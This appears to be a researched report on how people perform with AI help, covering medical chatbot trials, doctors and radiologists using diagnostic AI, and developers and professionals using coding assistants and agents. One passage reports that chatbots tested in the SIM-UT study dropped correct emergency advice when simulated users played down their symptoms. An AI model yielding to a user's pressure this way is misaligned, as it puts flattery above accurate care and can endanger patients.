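The models were much weaker at choosing the right course of action. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o was right in 64.7 per cent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 and Llama 3 in 48.8, an average of 56.3 per cent. Participants with chatbots were right in under 44.2 per cent of cases, no different from the control group. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

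In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming conditions, but people with and without a chatbot did equally well at choosing what to do.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. The BCG consultants who used GPT-4o also had more confidence in it afterward than its abilities justified.

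Even with perfect communication, users would have been about 56 per cent accurate, which was the models' average. That may not be far above what people achieve alone. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions and found accuracies of 57.8 to 76.0 per cent for language models and 47.3 to 62.4 per cent for laypeople. Symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5 to 90.0 per cent, so the choice of app matters a great deal.

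A German trial removed the problem of incomplete descriptions by giving ChatGPT the whole description of each case. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 27 cases based on descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Six hundred laypeople each read one case and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating themselves. They then saw advice that had already been generated, either by ChatGPT or by Ada, one of the best-performing symptom-checking apps, and chose again.

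With Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. With ChatGPT's, it barely changed, going from 54.8 to 54.2 per cent. A complete description was therefore not enough to make ChatGPT useful. In separate interviews, people using the two systems complained of generic responses and said that too much information overwhelmed them. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT's advice was less accurate than Ada's or just harder to act on. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions, and they spent only about four minutes on the whole survey.

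### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers would prefer to find such failures without recruiting more than a thousand people, which is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues tried two common alternatives. One was to test the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent, but their scores barely predicted how well their users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

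The other shortcut was to have GPT-4o play the patient. It was given a scenario, told to act as someone without medical knowledge, and allowed to consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Their performance on each scenario was unrelated to that of the human participants for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing an action.

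The simulated patients were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people vary far more in what they mention and believe.

### Newer models and other objections

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are a lower bound on what newer models could do. But the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, so greater medical knowledge could barely have raised that figure. Any large gain in naming conditions would have to come from a chatbot that gets better information from users and gives them answers they can use. The models had much more room to improve at choosing an action.

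That improvement is hard to measure because the test format can change the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. That figure came from only four cases, each in 16 versions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave several 2026 models a case of severe asthma and made them answer with a letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When the models could answer in their own words, both recommended emergency care every time.

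Free text sometimes produced worse scores. On the four original emergencies, six newer models underrated the urgency in 17 per cent of answers with the original format and in 50 per cent with free text. In all of those free-text failures, the model told the patient to be seen the same day. This advice fell between two of the four categories and was counted as the less urgent one. Across all 60 cases in the original study, the format made little difference, and average scores ranged from 78.7 to 84.4 per cent.

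Bean and colleagues also made the models choose from a fixed list of actions, so the 56.3 per cent figure might have been different in another format. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without chatbots, because both groups answered the same questions.

A more serious objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. A participant paid £2.25 to imagine a headache may describe it less carefully than someone who has one. A real patient can also answer questions about where it hurts without rereading a written scenario. But real patients may be frightened or confused, and they don't have a doctor's clear written description of their symptoms to work from. The control group was acting too, but acting could have hurt the chatbot groups more, because a chatbot depends on what its user types.

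### Chatbots that interview the user

Doctors take a history by asking about the patient's symptoms and background until they have what they need, so the patient doesn't have to know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the organised case that most medical benchmarks start with. It cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

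In the Oxford study's model-alone condition, the model didn't have to get the symptoms from a user, because it received a full scenario that doctors had written. An AI system needs the symptoms to diagnose someone, so part of what looks like human interference is the work of supplying them, which this condition didn't require.

Ordinary chatbots ask users few questions about their health concerns. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two systems. The standard chatbot asked no questions in 90.1 per cent of its first replies, compared with 4.2 per cent for one designed to seek context.

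The best evidence that interviewing helps comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were reporting their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking for information, using either the standard questions medical students learn or questions the AI chose. Accuracy averaged about 28 per cent higher with these four than with the user-led one. The right diagnosis was among the AI's top five in 77.5 per cent of cases with the standard questions and 72.1 per cent when the AI chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

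These participants had real symptoms, which answers one objection to the Oxford trial. But the accuracy figures depend on the minority who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and the researchers could not check those reports. The AI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so the comparison isn't a full expert benchmark.

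*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller Google study in a Boston clinic, where a system called AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 per cent. Blinded assessors rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the doctors' lists, but the doctors had access to AMIE's conversation and suggestions before seeing the patient, so their lists were not independent of AMIE's. The study had no control group, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

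*MedRoundsQA* (2026) analysed 943 failed consultations by three models and found that in 30 per cent the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In another 40 per cent, the model had enough information but did not commit to a diagnosis.

A chatbot can also abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. They recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then backed down when the user minimised the symptoms with remarks like "it's basically stopped". Real patients do talk themselves out of going to hospital, but these users were simulated, and given the Oxford results it is hard to know how often chatbots would back down with real people.

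The interviewing systems have therefore narrowed the gap between what the patient knows and what the AI is told. Neither Google study measured the other half of the Oxford problem, which is whether patients pick the right diagnosis from the list and choose the right action. SymptomAI's scores are for the AI's own list, and every patient in the Boston study went on to see a doctor.

Two larger trials may add evidence. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes an ongoing nationwide randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is closer to the Oxford study. It compares laypeople using a chatbot with laypeople using ordinary internet search. The trial enrolled 6,360 people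 and finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

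## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

In the best-known early trial, doctors got almost no benefit from chatbot technology. They should benefit more than members of the public, because they train for years to report the symptoms that matter and pick the right diagnosis from a list, both of which the public did badly with a chatbot.

### GPT-4 as an optional extra

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. For each case, all the doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one, then named the most likely and suggested up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

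The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from four points lower to eight points higher. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

That lead calls for caution because it rests on three runs of the model and its confidence interval runs from two points to 30. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors had to write their own, so part of the gap comes from better prompting. Only four of the 19 marks for each case were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. Most of the rest rewarded listing evidence, which a chatbot does in seconds and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not do thoroughly.

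No one yet knows why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked the AI poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Doctors did better with GPT-4 on decisions about treatment and care. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors assessed five such cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that doctors using a chatbot for such decisions did as well as the chatbot did alone.

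### Two opinions and a synthesis

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve the way doctors and AI worked together. They used the same cases and marking scheme as Goh's team, but gave GPT-4 a long prompt that imposed a procedure. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed all the diagnoses in a table, with a short critique of each and a note of whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both. The doctor could discuss the table with the AI before submitting a final answer.

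Seventy doctors were randomly assigned to two groups. In one, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the paper's results and 90 per cent according to its abstract. Using the AI raised doctors' scores to a level not significantly below the AI's own, but neither group that used it did better than the AI alone.

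The 75 per cent is the 43 doctors' score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's, rather than the score of a separate control group. Their rise to 82 per cent therefore includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The 85 per cent is more convincing because it comes from comparing different doctors, whom the researchers assigned at random.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement on the 2023 trial, since the AI alone had scored about the same both times. That is plausible, but no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The doctors were also more used to AI, with about 67 per cent using it more than once a month, compared with 42 per cent in the earlier trial. The design may have helped most by giving doctors who pasted in the case a full analysis covering what the test required, without their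 having to know what to ask.

### Who goes first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one meets. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may keep it when the AI offers a better one, and so under-rely on the AI. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first, that answer becomes the anchor, and the doctor may over-rely on it.

Doctors' overall scores in Everett's trial differed by only three points depending on whether they saw the AI's opinion first. That difference could easily be chance, because the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was better than the average doctor on these cases, so being drawn towards its answer would usually have helped, but seeing a weaker AI's opinion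 first could well do harm.

The AI was also subject to anchoring. When the doctor went first, the AI received the case and the doctor's answers together, with an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering the answers. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had received them, and in 3 per cent when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

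This weakens the point of a second opinion, since a doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may take that as confirmation. The AI listed five diagnoses, though, so it could still add two to the doctor's three. The researchers didn't score these analyses separately, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. Withholding the doctor's answers until the AI has finished would prevent the problem, but the wording of the case could still influence the AI. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues in a referral note alter the AI's advice when the clinical facts stay the same, and found that they do.

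### How radiologists weigh AI predictions

The clearest evidence on under-reliance comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

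The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that disease was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

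The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. The AI did not have this history, so the radiologists could contribute useful information. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of radiologists.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two. In terms of odds, it is roughly:

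final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives a particular prediction for patients with the disease than for patients without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, both exponents should be 1.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct odds are then 9 to 4, or a 69 per cent chance. The formula gives odds of about 0.52 to 1, or 34 per cent, so the radiologist has moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough.

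Underweighting of this kind can't explain why some readings got worse, since a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray and may have been based on the same shadow. If they were, the AI's prediction adds nothing new and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. A radiologist who makes this mistake still raises it to 34 per cent, an increase that is too large here but would be too small if the AI had found something new.

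Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI. The AI was an image classifier that gave a probability without reasons, so the result may not apply to chatbots that explain themselves. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice had a large effect. Compared with doctors without advice, those who got the model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate and those who got a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though either gain could be due to chance.

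### Training doctors to use AI

If doctors misjudge AI's output, training might help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a course that covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The course lasted 20 hours, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the trial. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent on average, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent.

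This gain is far larger than those in the American trials, and the paper presents it as a case for training. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of giving trained doctors access to GPT-4o, not the effect of training. The doctors without AI also scored about 30 points lower than their American counterparts, so if the cases were similarly hard, the Pakistani doctors had more room to improve. GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it.

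Doctors outperformed the AI in 31 per cent of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor's knowledge should help in such cases. However, the finding comes from a secondary analysis, and some doctors would beat the AI on some cases through chance differences in marking.

Another trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors with 20 hours of AI training could spot bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

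That average covers all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The doctors could ignore the recommendations, and their course had taught them to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have prevented a larger drop. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

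Doctors can rely on AI too little or too much. Radiologists gave about a quarter of the proper weight to a good AI prediction, while doctors in Pakistan followed bad AI recommendations. Telling all doctors to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

### Time saved in rheumatology

AI can be useful even if doctors' answers don't improve. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in Europe. The researchers randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatic diseases with or without it. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

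The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3 per cent of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0 per cent without it, but they took an average of 94 seconds per case with it and 206 without. Similar accuracy in less than half the time would help a busy clinic, provided that the result holds beyond the three cases tested, which were taken from published reports.

More worryingly, the doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before using Prof. Valmed, doctors in the AI group were right 22 per cent of the time and put their confidence at 39 per cent. Afterwards they were right 33 per cent of the time and put their confidence at 57 per cent. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3 per cent. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggested that the doctors relied on it substantially too much, though the matching scores don't prove that they copied it.

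Medical students did much better with a different AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students also worked on three cases, and named the right disease 77.5 per cent of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4 per cent without it. Students using the model also beat the model alone, a rare sign of synergy, but with only three cases, one chance error by the model could account for this. The students succeeded where qualified doctors did not, probably more because of the AI and the choice of cases than because of who was using the AI.

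### From written cases to patients

The cases in these trials, like the Oxford scenarios, were already written up, so the AI did not have to question or examine a patient. Goh's team replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. This tests reasoning more fairly, but a doctor still had to notice the rash first. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed doctors had these skills, and that the written format may favour models trained on similar texts.

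*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is a Spanish study in which 13 family doctors had to gather the facts themselves, in 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of those without it. The assistant added about 35 seconds to a consultation.

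This is encouraging, because the assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions had brought out. But doctors without it couldn't look anything up, so the study doesn't measure how much the assistant adds beyond ordinary resources. The paper also lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations. And the Oxford trial found that simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people use a chatbot.

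The study also has an unusually good measure of over-reliance, because the assistant produced diagnoses even when the doctor could not see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for doctors who could not. Difficult cases mislead both doctors and the AI, so only the gap of about 17 points can be attributed to the advice, and even that could be chance.

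Trials with real patients are scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested PreA, a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't, and their diagnoses, tests ordered and treatments did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors weren't copying PreA, but it also means that PreA had no detectable effect on their decisions. Neither this trial nor the Boston study of AMIE shows that AI makes doctors more accurate with real patients.

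The doctor's role in gathering facts may not be permanent either. In June 2026, TNW reported on studies of two systems, AMIE and Mira, which found that AI can now reason like a doctor in a simulator. TNW added that this is still far from doing so in a real hospital.

### Whether expertise helps a doctor use AI

In the Spanish study, the doctors who were least accurate on their own gained the most.

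| Doctors, by accuracy without AI | Change with AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +34.8 |
| Second quarter | +10.7 |
| Third quarter | +2.4 |
| Highest quarter | −3.0 |

These figures exaggerate the pattern. Each quarter contains only three or four doctors, and some doctors had as few as five consultations without AI. A good doctor who was unlucky in those five would count as weak, then seem to improve greatly with AI when her luck returned to normal.

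*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reported a similar result among 28 doctors at four levels, from those just out of residency to consultant haematologists. The specialists did better at first, but once all the doctors had seen the diagnoses suggested by language models, their performance no longer differed significantly by level. With seven doctors at each level, the study could have missed a moderate gap.

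In other trials, seniority made little difference. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 gave no clear benefit to either fully qualified doctors or those still in training, and in Everett's, years of experience had no significant effect on scores. Expertise helps doctors working alone, but these trials give no sign that it makes them better at using AI. The written format may partly explain this, since it leaves out questioning and examining patients, where experienced doctors have the most to add.

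How well doctors know their own accuracy may matter more than seniority in determining who benefits from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from it, but those with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

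## Non-programmers and experienced developers using AI to program

The results from the consultants doing data science suggested that AI helps non-experts most where they can check its work. If so, it should help them a good deal with programming, since anyone can run a program and see what it does, while a patient can't quickly test a diagnosis. In 2022, people who couldn't program matched professionals at copying web pages with AI. On harder work, running the program was a less reliable check, and even experienced developers misjudged whether AI was helping them.

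### Copying web pages with GPT-3

In *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (Campero et al., 2022), 50 people with no programming experience and 100 programmers built web pages using GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. The non-programmers did about as well as the programmers, at lower cost.

The task was very narrow. According to the supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, participants copied two mock-up pages, one with 27 components such as buttons and links and the other with 13. In special software built by the researchers, a participant typed a description such as "Green button that says 'Learn More'", GPT-3 wrote the code, and the button appeared for the participant to drag into place. If it looked wrong, the participant could delete it and describe it again. The researchers had prepared GPT-3 with 15 examples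 of descriptions and matching code.

Unlike most of the studies so far, this one compared non-experts and experts using the same AI. The programmers were about 7 per cent faster than the non-programmers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also cost about 20 per cent more, but the interval ran from 2 per cent less to 46 per cent more, so the saving from using non-programmers is less certain than the headline suggests.

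Campero and colleagues call the result a very strong form of synergy, because neither the non-programmers nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone. But the study didn't test non-programmers without AI, and people who can't program have long been able to make simple websites with drag-and-drop builders. GPT-3 needed a person's help largely because it couldn't see the mock-ups or move anything on the screen. Later models can read images, which removes much of the person's role.

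The marking also covered only what a visitor would notice, with each component earning up to four points for its position, content, colour and function. Nobody marked the quality of the code, which hardly matters for two practice pages but would for a working website. Referees for *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the paper that grew out of this work, questioned the reliance on a single task, according to its peer-review file. One objected that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent can cripple a software system. The team dropped the GPT-3 experiments from the published paper.

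### Experienced developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who, unlike non-programmers, already knew a large program well. They worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

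Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes that other developers asked for, and the researchers collected screen recordings.

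Jobs took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts outside the trial predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

A developer does each job only once, with or without AI, so he never sees how long it would have taken the other way. That makes a wrong impression of whether AI saves time easy to form and hard to correct. The developers could also ignore the AI on jobs where they expected it to be no use, so they must often have used it when they would have been quicker without it.

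The result applies to an unusual group of developers, who already knew where everything was in their code and whose projects had high standards for accepting changes. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other settings, or that later models would slow the same people.

### Newer tools and the problem of measuring them

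In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers took part again, and their tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

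The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another finished none of the jobs on which he wasn't allowed to use AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the problem. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a job had taken.

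METR considers its estimates a probable lower bound, because losing the jobs where AI helps most would make the measured saving too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support for that. AI saved 6 per cent of the time overall, but 12 per cent on jobs that the developers had predicted would go much faster with it. The developers could apparently tell to some extent which jobs suited AI, and they were holding those jobs back.

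People report much larger gains when asked directly. In a METR survey conducted between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers estimated a median speedup of 3x from AI, and a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. The gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI to do work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of days, even though her project didn't much need one.

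There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown. The trial involved different people and a different measure, so the two findings don't strictly conflict, but it shows how far such impressions can be from the truth. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

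A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and its design can't show how either group compares with people who have no AI.

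The early-2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how today's tools affect experienced developers' speed. These developers are probably faster with AI now, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Delegating to an agent

People can now also use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as reading files, writing code, running it and correcting their own errors. A person can hand over a whole task and look only at the result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked and decided how much to hand over.

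The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. They all used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an assessment that a major American software company had used to hire data scientists. Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on their answers to questions about their data-science skills, not their job titles. Two of the product managers counted as experts.

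The assignment was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data had no record of who had left. They had to invent a reasonable stand-in for that record and be clear about what the analysis could and couldn't prove.

Before the study, the researchers had found that an agent given only the instructions makes a mistake called label leakage. Suppose it labels anyone with few meetings and little evening work as having left. It then uses the same data on meetings and evening work to train a model that predicts who left. The model scores above 90 per cent and the finished notebook (a document combining code, results and explanation) looks excellent, but the model only reproduces the agent's own rule and has learned nothing about why people leave.

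Participants had 30 minutes. The researchers marked each notebook for completeness and for validity, which covered how participants handled missing data, their choice of stand-in, and leakage. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what their model did. The table groups participants by how they began.

| How the person began | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
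| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke the task down | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

One designer sent the agent only two prompts during the session. The first gave the full instructions, and the second asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was 100 per cent complete, but he scored zero on understanding because he could not explain how the model worked and had not realised that the data lacked a record of departures. An expert data scientist understood everything he had done but completed only an eighth of the task. Across the group, people who stayed more involved tended to produce less complete notebooks (a correlation of −0.59) but understand them better (0.73).

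Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence on completeness. Of the 15 people who built a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had label leakage. One more case among the experts would have made their rate higher than the novices'. Unfinished notebooks also had fewer chances to fail, because the researchers left out criteria that didn't apply, such as label leakage when no model had been trained.

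The stronger finding is that nobody whose notebook had the leak noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem. But three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, and one expert passed the work to three subordinate agents, didn't look at what they were doing, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

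The time limit explains some of the experts' apparent failure to finish. The company had given job applicants several days to do the task without AI, and an expert who has spent half an hour getting to know the data may well produce the best notebook by the end of the week. More time might have helped the novices less. One designer spent the session asking the agent sensible questions about statistics, built nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

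The participants chose their own way of working, so the study can't show that delegating caused the differences. It also had no group without AI and no expert benchmark. But the researchers also tested the agent by itself, which helps explain what the novices contributed. Those who pasted in the instructions and accepted the agent's output mostly handed in its work, including its flaw. Bojinov made a similar point about the technologists at IG.

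### Checking the agent's work

Several participants did try to check the work. The designer who sent two prompts asked the agent to review itself, and a software engineer had agents criticise one another. Both ended with complete notebooks but missed the leak. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which proposes a way of studying how developers work with agents, treats asking for a test and running one as different evidence. An agent that misses a problem when writing code may also miss it on review. The AI model that Ma and colleagues used to help with the marking also sometimes missed leakage. Human markers corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly scores for model validity, where these misses occurred.

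Reading the agent's work was not enough either. One designer said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for faults in a finished analysis. Most caught mistakes that were plain from the text, such as excluding everyone who had not used the product under study. Nobody noticed that the text treated correlations of about −0.005 as meaningful when they amount to no relationship, a mistake readers could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers.

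Seven of the twelve novices also supervised the agent less closely than they had said they would, and none supervised it more closely. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished notebooks, but those notebooks were no better than anyone else's. Their self-assessments, like those of the developers in METR's trial, were a poor guide to how well the work had gone.

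### What running a program doesn't test

Running the program did not help the designers notice label leakage. If anything, it made the problem harder to notice, because the code ran without errors and reported high accuracy. Unlike Maya, the restaurant accountant, the designers had no figures of their own to check the result against.

Running a program also tests only the cases someone tries. Suppose a booking system fails once in every 1,000 bookings, perhaps when a customer's stay runs past the end of the year. If its maker tries 20 bookings at random, there is a 98 per cent chance that none will fail. If the system then takes 10,000 bookings a month, about ten will fail each month. A programmer might notice the mistake in the dates by reading the code.

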